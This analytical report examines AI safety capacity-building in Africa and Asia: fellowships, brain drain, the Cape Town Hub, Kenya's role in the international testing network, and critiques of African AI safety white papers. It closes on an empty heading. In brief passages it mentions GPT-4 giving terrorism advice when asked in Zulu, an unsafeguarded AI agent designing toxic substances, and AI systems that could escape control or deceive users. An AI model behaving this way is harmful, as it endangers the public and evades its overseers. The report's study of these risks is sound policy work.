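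Trust between Chinese and Western researchers could be very valuable, because it may allow them to agree on how to test a dangerous model, or warn each other about a failure, even when their governments are on bad terms. But this is a different benefit from training researchers in poorer countries. An Indonesian researcher would gain only if SASH selected them, and SASH has not published a list of its fellows.

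The fellowship is also meant for people who already have a research record. SASH offers up to US$30,000 for computing per project, more than seventy times what the Cape Town organisers budgeted per fellow, not counting their sponsor's help. With that money, a team in Singapore could run experiments that most beginners would not yet know how to design.

Singapore may be easier than the United States for some researchers to enter, particularly those from China, but the timetable was tight. Applications closed on 10 July, which left a little over ten weeks for selection, offers, entry permits and travel, compared with the sixteen weeks MATS allowed for its autumn round.

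Singapore also has a government AI safety institute, linked to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, whose work is funded by a $50 million national research grant, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The government is interested in questions that matter across Asia, including how well models behave in several languages. A fellow with a useful result would have an obvious official audience nearby. However, SASH did not name the institute among the mentors' employers and has not said which policy bodies will work with the fellows. The Digital Trust Centre aims to build up talent for Singapore, which may suit a Malaysian researcher who wants a job there but not a Malaysian university that hopes the researcher will return.

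Part of the hub's money comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which in 2025 listed a recommendation of $336,000 for it from Jaan Tallinn, $36,000 of which depended on donations from others. The receiving charity was Impact Academy Limited, presumably the organisation behind the placement fellowship. If so, it has supported training in Bangalore, placements in the West and a centre in Singapore.

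FAR.AI has also been involved in all three efforts. It was one of Impact Academy's placement partners, its staff helped with the Bangalore pilot, and it supplies at least one mentor in Singapore. Moving a fellowship does not by itself increase the number of people who can supervise one. Singapore's Chinese and local mentors do add to that number, because few of the programmes in London or Berkeley draw on them.

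The fellowship should have been in its third week by 7 October 2026, but SASH does not seem to have confirmed publicly that it began on time.

### Does the region lose its best people?

Critics of placements abroad worry about brain drain. They fear that the most capable people will take jobs with their hosts and stay, so the region that educated them will gain nothing. The damage could be especially serious in a field this small. If a country has three people who can supervise safety research and two of them move to London, every beginner at home has to rely on the one who remains.

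This criticism applies most to Impact Academy. It looked for people whom a local university would badly want as lecturers, sent them to richer countries and offered the best a chance to stay. Remote mentoring avoids the initial move, but a good student may still leave afterwards. Singapore's fellows go home after eleven weeks unless they find something else, though they will have met potential employers from several countries.

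A fellowship adds to emigration only when its fellows would otherwise have stayed. Software engineers at large technology firms often have other chances to emigrate. If the 42% emigration rate that Okolo and Raji cite applied to ten of Impact Academy's fellows, about four would have left anyway, and the fellowship could have caused at most six departures. Without the fellowship, those four might have spent their careers on advertising software instead of AI safety, but the number of people at home would have been the same.

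Defenders of placements say that emigrants send back knowledge and contacts, and that some return. Economists have tested both claims on other skilled workers. In *The Economic Consequences of 'Brain Drain' of the Best and Brightest* (2012), John Gibson and David McKenzie tracked former top students from Ghana, Micronesia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and Tonga wherever they had gone. Many had emigrated, and many of those had since returned. Most emigrants from the poorer countries sent money home. Emigrants and returnees passed on much information about jobs and study abroad, but those still abroad shared little knowledge with businesses or governments at home.

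This supports part of the defence, since a Kenyan researcher at Berkeley would probably help younger Kenyans apply for fellowships, which would matter a great deal to people who need references and advice. She would be less likely to help a ministry in Nairobi write its AI policy unless somebody arranged it. The comparison is imperfect because four of the five countries Gibson and McKenzie surveyed are small or fairly small, none has an AI industry like India's, and researchers can now work together online much more easily than they could then.

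Gibson and McKenzie also found that by far the largest gain was the increase in the migrants' own incomes. Whether the region gained therefore depends partly on whether gains to people who have left it are counted. The higher salary of a Ghanaian in London should count for a funder who wants to improve the lives of Ghanaians, but not for one who wants Ghana to have its own safety researchers.

Encouragingly, some people in AI safety have joined foreign institutions while still helping people at home. Cecil Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge. Taufeeque, a graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, has worked for FAR.AI while managing research at Axiom Futures. But emigrants who have lost touch with home are harder to find, so such help is probably less common than these examples suggest.

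Some defenders think that location hardly matters, because the worst risks are global. If a researcher finds a way to stop models from helping to make a biological weapon, people in Lagos benefit even if she works in London. She may also find it sooner there, with better colleagues and more computing power. This is a good argument for sending some people abroad. It also fits the stated aim of Impact Academy, which said it would help talented people everywhere contribute to safe AI but did not promise to build research centres in their home countries.

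The argument is much weaker for work that depends on being in a particular country. A researcher who leaves Colombia will find it harder to notice how people there misuse a new model, and harder still to persuade the Colombian government to act. Teaching a weekly class in Bogotá is also harder from Berkeley than from a local university. So a placement abroad can help AI safety overall but do little for safety research in Colombia.

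None of the three programmes has published the outcomes needed to settle the matter for its own fellows. The organisers would need to report where each fellow lived before the programme and one and three years after it, and whether those abroad still worked with anyone at home. The cohorts are small enough that the organisers could collect this information with a few emails a year.

More fellows might return if there were money for it. Six months at the Cape Town rate of $3,000 a month would cost $18,000, enough for a former fellow to go back, teach a course and look for a permanent post. Finding the post would be the difficult part. Even after the best-known fellowships, many people do not go straight into a job. *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, an analysis of more than 600 people from nine programmes, found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. Most of those programmes are in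 or near the main centres, where safety jobs are most common. Someone who goes home to Bogotá or Bangalore needs an employer there, and none of the three programmes in this section was designed to create one.

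## A university centre and a government seat: Cape Town and Kenya

A fellowship ends after a few months, and the fellow then needs an employer. A university can offer a lecturing post that lasts for decades, degrees that other employers recognise, and new students to supervise every year. A government institute can also offer jobs, as well as direct contact with ministers and the companies that build AI.

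Such institutions are scarce. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve African projects that tested AI systems, or assessed other people's tests, between late 2022 and 2025. All twelve ran on research grants, free computing credits or other time-limited resources. The researchers found no project with its own computers, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. They studied only projects with good public records, so they may have missed some, but a less documented project is unlikely to have had much better resources.

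Two attempts to build more lasting capacity are a research centre at the University of Cape Town (UCT) and Kenya's membership in an international network of government testing bodies.

### The African Hub in Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened on 28 September 2025 as a joint project of UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) pay for it through AI4D, a programme that supports 13 such laboratories.

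Jonathan Shock, who leads UCT's AI Initiative, said at the launch that much safety work had focused on existential risk and given far less attention to peace and security in African societies. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) reports that he wanted urgent work on election disinformation, AI-driven surveillance and the effects on jobs. The Hub also intends to work on security, which AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines as defending AI systems against deliberate attack.

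The UCT AI Initiative has planned two courses at honours level, which in South Africa is a year of study after a first degree. One is interdisciplinary and the other, in the mathematics department, covers technical AI safety. There would be places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The Hub also planned workshops on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave to find weaknesses to fix, and a course in AI diplomacy for African policymakers. Hackathons would take place every quarter, and the Hub would share free teaching material with the other AI4D laboratories in Africa.

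The Hub aims to train at least 20 researchers from at least seven countries, produce at least six publications and have a "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries. These targets are modest for a three-year plan. The student places already total 20, so filling them would meet the training target if the students came from enough countries, and six publications would be two a year. The policy target is the hardest to judge, because ministries consult many people and rarely say whose advice they took. None of the targets is for the number of trainees who go on to work at an African institution, though that result would distinguish a permanent centre from another fellowship.

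By late 2026, the Hub had few public results. Its clearest step was a master's fellowship to map AI's harms in Africa and the gaps in how governments deal with them. The fellowship is due to run from 2026 to 2028, and the UCT AI Initiative had closed applications. The Hub was also a partner in a competition offering $10,000 in prizes for African safety tools, according to AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition*, though the prize is named after another organisation, the Centre for AI Security and Access. The Hub does not seem to have announced a first honours class, a publication or a change in any country's policy.

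The master's fellowship addresses a gap in the documentation of AI incidents in Africa. Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI policy at the United Nations, has described searching databases of AI incidents for "Africa" and getting results about African Americans. She knew of universities in Nigeria and South Africa where students had trouble contesting marks given by an AI system, but such cases rarely reach the international press. A government that wants to regulate automated marking would find a documented list of cases more useful than a general warning about bias.

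The slow start is partly due to the academic calendar. South African universities begin their year in February, so a course that was not ready five months after the launch would have to wait until February 2027. A doctoral student who started then would still be writing a thesis in September 2028, when the Hub's first three years end.

The university makes the Hub more durable than a fellowship. Shock is an associate professor of mathematics, so he could presumably keep supervising students if the aid money stopped. The Hub also has unusually good access to policymakers, because Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center, was a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy.

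UCT may do more for researchers elsewhere through a related project, the African Compute Initiative. The university has a computing cluster with room to expand. Shock said in February 2026 that UCT would add AI chips and an online platform for researchers at other African universities. In June, the UCT AI Initiative reported that 35 African experts had discussed the service's design at a first workshop, held with the Mozilla Foundation. If the service opens, a safety researcher in Kampala could run experiments without moving or applying to an American company for credits.

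### Does Kenya have a safety institute?

Kenya was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

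The network tries to make its members' tests of AI models more rigorous and easier to compare. It met in Seoul in summer 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, which covers choosing suitable tests, comparing results fairly and finding out what a model can do at its best. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists three new papers by members France, Singapore and Canada. The French paper could be particularly useful to Kenya because it advises testers with little money to identify the decision a test will inform, then start small.

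Whether Kenya has its own institute depends on what counts as one. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, an analysis by CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the national AI strategy of March 2025 said only that the country would "potentially develop" a national AI risk and safety institute. Yet the Swahili section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on one of the network's joint tests, names "Kenya AISI" as its contributor. Adan and colleagues report that this body has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record that it has its own computing power.

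A member evidently does not need a full institute. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the participants in another joint test as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". Kenya's seat grew out of such an office. President Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, and Thigo represented the country in San Francisco eight months later. The evidence suggests that Kenya has a small official team that can take part in international tests, but nothing like Singapore's institute, which has a university base and a $50 million research grant.

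A Senate bill that had its first reading on 2 April 2026 would create a more formal body, the Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). The bill's main purpose is to regulate how people use AI in Kenya, so the commissioner might never test a model. In September 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) still described the country as moving towards an AI policy.

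### What Kenya got from its seat

Membership has given Kenyan staff practical experience. By late 2026 the network had published three joint tests, and Kenya was recorded as taking part in two. In the multilingual test of February 2025, Kenyan staff judged models' Swahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore chose the tools, wrote the instructions for the human judges and ran the models.

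Kenya did more in the July 2025 test, which dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its staff built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents would need. Among the countries not leading the exercise, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenyan staff also co-authored the final reports on both tests. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own system and supplied the framework for scoring them.

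Adan and colleagues recorded what every member did across the three tests:

| Member | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led | Tests in which it ran models | Tests in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
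| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model. Canada is rich, so poverty can't fully explain this. Both countries may have preferred to work on languages and leave the computing to Singapore, which would be a sensible division of work. The published reports describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so Kenya may have done more than they show.

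Still, Kenya's position has a practical drawback. In the agent test, the AI models' scores differed from human reviewers' scores most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Swahili, but they did not control the scoring. Nothing in the public record shows that Kenya could check, without asking another member to run the test, whether a new model was more likely to help with mobile-money fraud.

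Repeating the multilingual test may be easier than Adan and colleagues imply. They say its records give Kenya no right to repeat it, but Vij and colleagues report that the questions and scoring measures are publicly available through Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing software. One of the two models tested, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters, so it would need about 54 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single data-centre chip. A Kenyan team with a programmer and some time could therefore rent one chip and repeat the Gemma 2 half of the test.

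The seat's diplomatic value is harder to isolate. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that Kenya led countries to adopt a resolution on AI at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025. InterMedia, a journal on media and regulation, attributes the country's influence partly to the envoy's office, which predates the network. So Kenya may have won its seat because it was already influential, rather than gained influence from the seat.

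### How the people involved see it

Thigo, Shock and Okolo were among the speakers at a roundtable on safe and trusted AI hosted by AI Safety South Africa and ILINA in February 2026. They were much less satisfied with African institutions than the launch speeches in Cape Town might suggest.

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Thigo said that African countries had some AI strategies but lacked the policies to carry them out and people with the right skills. He said that many of his public-sector colleagues thought AI meant ChatGPT, and that safety was such a low priority that they were not thinking about it. He did not offer Kenya as an exception or mention its institute. Because Thigo is the official who took Kenya into the network, his account is good evidence that the seat has not yet changed much inside government.

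Thigo also complained that African countries were wasting money by competing to build the best data centres when they needed to work together. Shock cited the Deep Learning Indaba and the African Compute Initiative as examples of cooperation. Sharing makes particular sense for safety testing because a model's faults in Swahili matter in both Kenya and Tanzania, so the two countries don't each need to pay for the same test. Proposals for a single African AI safety institute are based on the same reasoning.

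Thigo's most practical suggestion was that officials write audits and safety standards into government contracts before signing them. Companies dislike audits, he said, but they want the contracts. A ministry could do this without a new law, but it would need someone able to judge the audits. Okolo thought safety institutes should do that job. In her work with the World Bank, she had seen African governments bombarded with offers of AI products that they often did not need and could not assess.

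### Who pays and who sets the agenda?

The fellowships have relied heavily on philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risk. The Hub relies on development aid, and it plans to focus particularly on the harm that fake images and disinformation do to women and girls. Kenya's team represents a government that wants investment and diplomatic influence as well as safety. In each case, the work resembles what one would expect the funder to want.

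The dependence objection starts from that resemblance. Critics argue that funders will choose the research questions, either directly or through researchers' guesses about what will win the next grant. Researchers may also avoid findings that would embarrass a sponsor, and the work stops when the sponsor loses interest. Okolo made a version of this argument at the roundtable. She wanted governments to have their own safety institutes so they would not have to rely on lenders, foreign organisations or philanthropists whose solutions might not fit African needs.

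Britain helps to pay for the Hub, its AI Security Institute has funded AI Safety South Africa, and it coordinates the network to which Kenya belongs. There is no sign that Britain has misused this position, but a change in British policy could weaken three of the continent's main links to AI safety work at once.

But the work's resemblance to the funder's interests does not prove that the funder chose it. Shock spoke at the roundtable about disinformation campaigns against female politicians around elections in Ghana, South Africa and Nigeria. He may have sought aid money because he already cared about that problem. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know which of the Hub's proposed projects the funders turned down.

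The funders say they want Africans to lead. At the Hub's launch, Maggie Gorman Vélez of the IDRC said the programme would help local experts develop their own solutions, and Emily Middleton, a British official, hoped for a centre of "Africa-led research". UCT's vice-chancellor, Mosa Moshabela, said Africa's future in AI must be secured "on its own terms". Thigo has described Kenya's work with Italy as "evolving beyond traditional aid" towards joint creation, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*. Such statements are common at launches and forums, so the funding terms are better evidence of whether Africans will lead.

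Adan and colleagues provide some of that evidence by distinguishing two kinds of control. A team controls the design if it decides what to test and how to score the results. It controls the infrastructure if nobody else can withdraw the computers, data, money or model access that the test needs. Only two of the twelve African projects had both kinds of control, and the researchers rated only those two as highly independent. Teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most.

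One of the two was Sunbird AI in Uganda, which tested speech recognition with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy. The other, a South African study of opinions in tweets, used university computers and paid cloud services and had no specific funding. By contrast, Lelapa AI in South Africa was only partly independent because it used free computing credits that Microsoft could withdraw. A team can therefore take foreign money and still be independent if it controls the money once it arrives. The researchers acknowledge that this finding follows partly from their definitions, which treat the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also count a grant as under the team's control while it lasts, which leaves out any pressure to please the funder before the next grant.

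Money for computers would not solve everything either. In one of the twelve studies, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which did all the analysis on a single ordinary graphics card. An African university could have afforded the card, but it would also have needed researchers with the time and skill to lead the study, which permanent posts provide.

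Funders could help most by committing for longer. A five-year grant for a lecturer's salary would give the university time to show that students wanted the course, and the university could perhaps take over the salary afterwards. Funders could also promise in writing that researchers may publish whatever they find. Such a promise matters as much from companies as from governments. UCT has received $1.6 million from Google's charitable arm for a medical AI platform. The grant is separate from the Hub, but UCT plans to teach people to attack commercial models and should be able to publish unfavourable findings about a donor's product.

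Funding the research from national budgets would replace the foreign funder with a government that also has an interest in the results. Surveillance is one of the Hub's stated concerns, and governments are among those most likely to carry it out. A Kenyan state institute might be the right body to test a foreign model for fraud, but it would find it awkward to report that the police were misusing one. A university with foreign funding may be freer to do so.

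## The argument for an African AI safety agenda

In August 2025, a month before the African Hub opened in Cape Town, 25 researchers published *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), a white paper arguing that the continent needs safety institutions of its own. It describes the dangers they see, reviews what African governments have done and makes five proposals. The group includes Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, whose organisations run the Hub; Cecil Abungu of ILINA; and an employee of the IDRC, which helps to fund the Hub. Several of them could benefit if funders accepted the argument, which is a good reason to check the evidence, though not to reject the argument.

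They define AI safety as the study of the risks of frontier models, including ethical, economic and environmental risks as well as technical and existential ones. They call their approach "socio-technical" because a system's danger depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on its code. Facial recognition cameras, for example, are more dangerous in a country whose government punishes its opponents, which is why activists in Zimbabwe worry about the cameras in Bulawayo.

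Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI is already harming people in Africa, and weak institutions make the harm worse.
2. Governments and companies elsewhere are designing the tests and rules that could reduce it, with little African involvement.
3. People who do not know African conditions will overlook some of the continent's problems.
4. African governments are doing too little to fill the gap.
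5. So Africa needs its own safety institutions and a larger part in international decisions.

Most of the white paper's evidence concerns the first and fourth steps. The third step may well be true, but Segun and colleagues offer little evidence for it.

### Three kinds of risk

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy sorted risks into four groups, which Okolo and Raji list as environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. Segun and colleagues instead use the three categories of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which makes African cases easier to compare with cases elsewhere.

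Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. Around Ghana's last presidential election, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts, and OpenAI banned its accounts. Segun and colleagues give no evidence that the comments changed any votes.

Malfunction means that a system does its job badly. In 2020, Meta's software for moderating posts in the Middle East and North Africa was wrong about 77% of the posts it flagged, which silenced harmless users. During the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, Meta's automated moderation failed to catch hate speech and violent content.

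Systemic risks come from the way AI changes a whole society, even if every system works and nobody misuses one. Several English-speaking African countries have spent a decade attracting call centres and other outsourced office work. An industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya, and outsourcing adds about $200 million to Ghana's economy. If a chatbot becomes cheaper than a call centre in Accra, companies will stop paying for the call centre. Segun and colleagues report that a chatbot introduced by MTN, a large African telecoms company, has already affected how many people the company employs to answer calls, but they do not say by how much.

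Some of the white paper's other examples involve little or no AI. The Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts was ordinary censorship. Rumours led people to attack health workers during the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, before most people could use AI to write anything. The white paper also claims that AI-altered audio worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election, but it cites a BBC article whose title concerns false claims about academic qualifications. These cases are good evidence that surveillance and false information do great damage where institutions are weak, but much weaker evidence of how much AI adds to that damage.

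The list also leaves a large gap by omitting biological weapons and AI systems that resist human control, although the definition at the start includes existential risk. One heading mentions "loss of control", but the text below it is about military drones and armed groups that might seize AI-enabled weapons. Darlington Akogo, who works on medical AI, filled part of that gap at a webinar on the white paper in September 2025. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports that he described an experiment in which an AI agent without safeguards designed toxic substances.

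### Where the 26.8% comes from

The white paper's main figure for African inactivity is that only 26.8% of the states measured showed "any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability". The figure comes from the first edition of an index by Adams's Global Center on AI Governance.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) covers 138 countries, 41 of them African. A local researcher in each country answered 1,862 questions on 19 subjects, including "safety, accuracy and reliability". On each subject, the researchers looked for laws or policies, government actions, and work by universities, companies or charities. Segun and colleagues counted an African country as active on safety if there was evidence of at least one of the three. Eleven of the 41 (26.8%) met this test, and only Kenya had all three.

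This is a low bar. In *Safety Accuracy and Reliability Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025), a draft policy can count as a framework and setting up a working group can count as a government action. One of the paper's examples of private activity is an AI ethics office at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company. Kenya's framework was a passage in its Digital Masterplan that called for a future national AI plan. That is not very concrete, and the share of countries where anyone was testing AI systems was probably much lower than 26.8%.

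The survey will have missed some work, since a small university group may leave no public record of its work. It covered November 2021 to November 2023, so the data were 21 months old when the white paper appeared. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework came too late to be included.

Segun and colleagues argue for a wide definition of safety, but their main statistic uses a narrow one. Adams and Stone treat safety mainly as technical measures that make AI systems work reliably, so a country with an excellent programme against election deepfakes might score zero on safety.

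It is also unclear whether Africa is unusual. ICTworks reports in a summary of the index that 38 of the 138 countries (28%) had taken steps on the same subject. If the two figures count the same things, 27 of the 97 countries outside Africa were active, which is also 28%. The worldwide figure may include only steps by governments, in which case the share outside Africa was higher.

Segun and colleagues also say that Africa had the lowest average score on safety. This could be true even if the shares are similar, because a score reflects how much a country has done. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) explains that the index also adjusts each country's results for the quality of its institutions, using World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as corruption, the rule of law and free expression. Two countries with identical policies can therefore get different results.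 The adjustment is reasonable because a law has little effect if nobody enforces it, but a low score can then reflect weak institutions as well as missing policies.

A second edition covers the period up to September 2025. Its 39 African countries averaged 22 out of 100, compared with about 35 worldwide, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Only 21% of the African measures it recorded were legally binding. The Center has reorganised the subjects since the first edition, so these results are not directly comparable with the 26.8%.

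### The five proposals

Segun and colleagues recommend that:

1. governments base their AI rules on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected;
2. the continent set up an African AI Safety Institute;
3. schools, universities and free online courses teach people how AI works and how to recognise false content made with it;
4. researchers build an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, and test it in at least 25 African languages;
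5. the African Union hold a forum on AI safety and security every year for at least ten years.

The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks on the continent, advise governments and try to get enough computing power to test frontier models. Judging by the white paper's examples, the last task matters most, because ChatGPT and Meta's moderation software are American. An institute that tested only African models would miss most of the systems that worry Segun and colleagues. They do not propose a host, budget or staff size, so it is hard to say how much of this work the institute could do.

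The early warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would scan social media, messaging services and radio in real time for "incendiary narratives", and pass warnings to communities, journalists and the authorities. Yet Segun and colleagues also warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition. A government could use such a system to stop protests. The human rights rules in the first proposal might prevent this, but the white paper does not specify who would control the system or whether it would read private messages. An independent operator that published all its warnings would be much safer than one that reported privately to the police.

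The forum already has official support on paper. The African Union's 2024 strategy called for an annual conference on AI safety and security, and the Union has since appointed advisers on AI and peace. Segun and colleagues mainly add a longer commitment, a yearly report on risks and incidents, and joint negotiation with technology companies. Joint negotiation could be valuable because 55 countries together are a much more important customer than any one of them.

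### Why worry about AI that does not exist yet?

Abungu had already made a different case with another group of co-authors. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, are concerned with future systems that could do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They thought the leading models might reach that level in five to ten years. Their argument runs as follows:

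1. Companies will probably build highly capable AI fairly soon, and people will use it almost everywhere.
2. Many Global South countries have weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour.
3. Highly capable AI would make these problems much worse, and might also escape human control.
4. Governments that wait until it arrives will have few ways to limit the damage at home.
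5. So they should try to influence its development now.

For the third step, Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers: poverty, more destructive wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the domination of local cultures by Western ones, and mass death. The evidence is better for some than for others. On war, they consider the objection that armed groups in poor countries lack the skill and computing power to use advanced AI weapons. They reply that such groups could get the weapons from smugglers or from foreign governments, as the warring sides in Sudan have reportedly obtained drones, and that prices will fall. This is a good reply, because a militia doesn't have to be able to design a weapon to use it.

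Their argument about manipulation is weaker. They cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. But they exclude China from their definition of the Global South, and someone who says in a survey that they trust AI may still doubt a particular message. They also argue that less educated people are easier to manipulate, but one of their main sources for this is a study of belief in scientific misinformation, not manipulation.

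Mass death differs from the other five dangers because it does not depend on local conditions. Strong courts and a varied economy would not protect anyone if an AI system with harmful goals killed most of humanity. Ghanaians have as much reason to fear this as Canadians do. Abungu and colleagues add that it would be especially unjust for people to die because of a technology that mainly benefited others. However, because the risk is not specific to Africa, it gives no reason to think Africans would understand it better than anyone else.

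The step from the fourth claim to the conclusion is the hardest to accept. Abungu and colleagues argue that users could get around a national ban with a virtual private network, that the relevant data centres may be abroad and that local regulators have few experts. But a government that cannot keep a chatbot out of the country will find it even harder to change how an American company trains one. Abungu and colleagues suggest appointing expert study groups, forming coalitions of like-minded countries and asking civil society groups abroad to press their own governments. These might work, though the paper gives no example of a coalition that changed an AI developer's plans.

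They may also underrate what governments can do at home. Independent courts and a free press would limit a dictator's use of AI no matter which company made it. Retraining call centre workers would help whether their jobs disappeared in 2027 or 2034.

### A shared team for the region

If African countries are to act, someone has to do the work. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, propose that countries share a team of experts, for these reasons:

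1. The risks of advanced AI will probably be more severe in Africa than elsewhere.
2. Governments need research on how those risks arise locally, and they have very little of it.
3. Most countries cannot build their own expertise quickly, since plans for national AI governance often allow one or two years or more.
4. By pooling experts and money, they could start sooner.
5. So a regional body should set up a joint team.

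The proposal relies on the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, launched in Kigali in April 2025. The Council would first bring existing experts together in a temporary working group, which would agree on a common position and speak for the region abroad. It would then create a permanent task force to check whether AI models in use met its safety standards. As countries formed their own teams, the task force would gradually become a place for them to share results.

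This plan is more modest than a continental institute, and countries could probably carry it out faster. The choice of host is more doubtful, because the Council exists mainly to promote an African AI industry, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation. A safety team inside it might come under pressure not to delay a popular product. Wiaterek and colleagues want the working group to be independent enough to collaborate with outsiders, but it would also need the right to publish results that the Council disliked.

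They also describe Africa as excluded from the international network of safety institutes, although Kenya already had a seat.

### How much should "AI safety" cover?

Segun and colleagues want the field to deal with biased lending, lost jobs and electronic waste. Abungu and colleagues insist that general concern about AI "will not suffice" and that governments must pay specific attention to highly capable systems. Abungu co-wrote both papers, so this isn't a dispute between Africans and Westerners, or even between two separate groups of Africans. But the difference in priorities affects how a small institute would spend its money.

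The best argument for a wide definition of AI safety is that governments have created institutes, summits and research budgets in its name. If the term covers only catastrophes, which may never happen, these will do little for people with real losses, such as a Kenyan who loses her job to a chatbot or an Ethiopian whose neighbours have read a false post about him. "AI safety without justice is just safety for some," Scott Timcke, who co-wrote the white paper, told the webinar.

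The index's second edition gives this complaint some support. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, but much of the work concerns technical safeguards. Only 49 of 135 countries had frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. Researchers found credible evidence of governments misusing AI in 35 countries.

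Supporters of a narrower definition can reply that people may be working on a harm even if nobody calls it AI safety. Labour ministries deal with redundancies, and election commissions deal with false claims about voting. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws. The officials who enforce those laws may be better placed to investigate a lending algorithm than a new safety institute would be. But this depends on the laws working, and Segun and colleagues say data protection is poorly enforced.

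There is also a good argument for the narrow definition, based on expertise. The white paper discusses African risks under ten headings, from cybercrime to the environment. An institute with ten researchers that assigned one to each would have nobody left for biological weapons or loss of control. The subjects also have little in common. Someone who measures toxic metals at a waste dump in Accra can't do much to help a colleague work out whether an AI agent is deceiving its users. And because victims of present harms can complain to a minister, an institute responsible for everything would probably keep postponing its work on future catastrophes, even though one of those could do more damage than all the other harms together.

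Defenders of the wide definition can answer that large funders in the United States and Europe already pay for research on catastrophic risk, so a small African institute might achieve more by studying what those researchers neglect. But safeguards that work in California do not always work in Africa, which weakens the case for this division of labour. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu, a failure relevant to researchers on both sides of the dispute.

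Some definitions fall in between. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* says that AI safety includes preventing harm to communities and democratic institutions, but treats AI governance, the wider set of rules and norms, as a distinct though overlapping subject. It also counts regulation as part of safety, however, so the boundary is still vague.

ILINA's test for its threat-modelling projects, whether a harm would occur without frontier AI, is easier to apply. The loss of call centre jobs to advanced chatbots would pass. The Ghanaian comments might pass, since people could have written them by hand but not as cheaply. The Nigerian government's request to Twitter and most electronic waste would fail. Using this test would bring the white paper closer to its definition, which refers to frontier models, while still covering both present and future harms.

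The test has a drawback, because older technology can be more dangerous than a new chatbot. Police in Uganda said that facial recognition cameras had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear what else the police will use the cameras for. A country that can afford only one public body for AI might reasonably give it a wide remit. The country could then reserve a fixed share of the body's budget, perhaps a quarter, for the most severe risks, so that more urgent complaints do not use up all the money.

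### Does being affected mean being needed?

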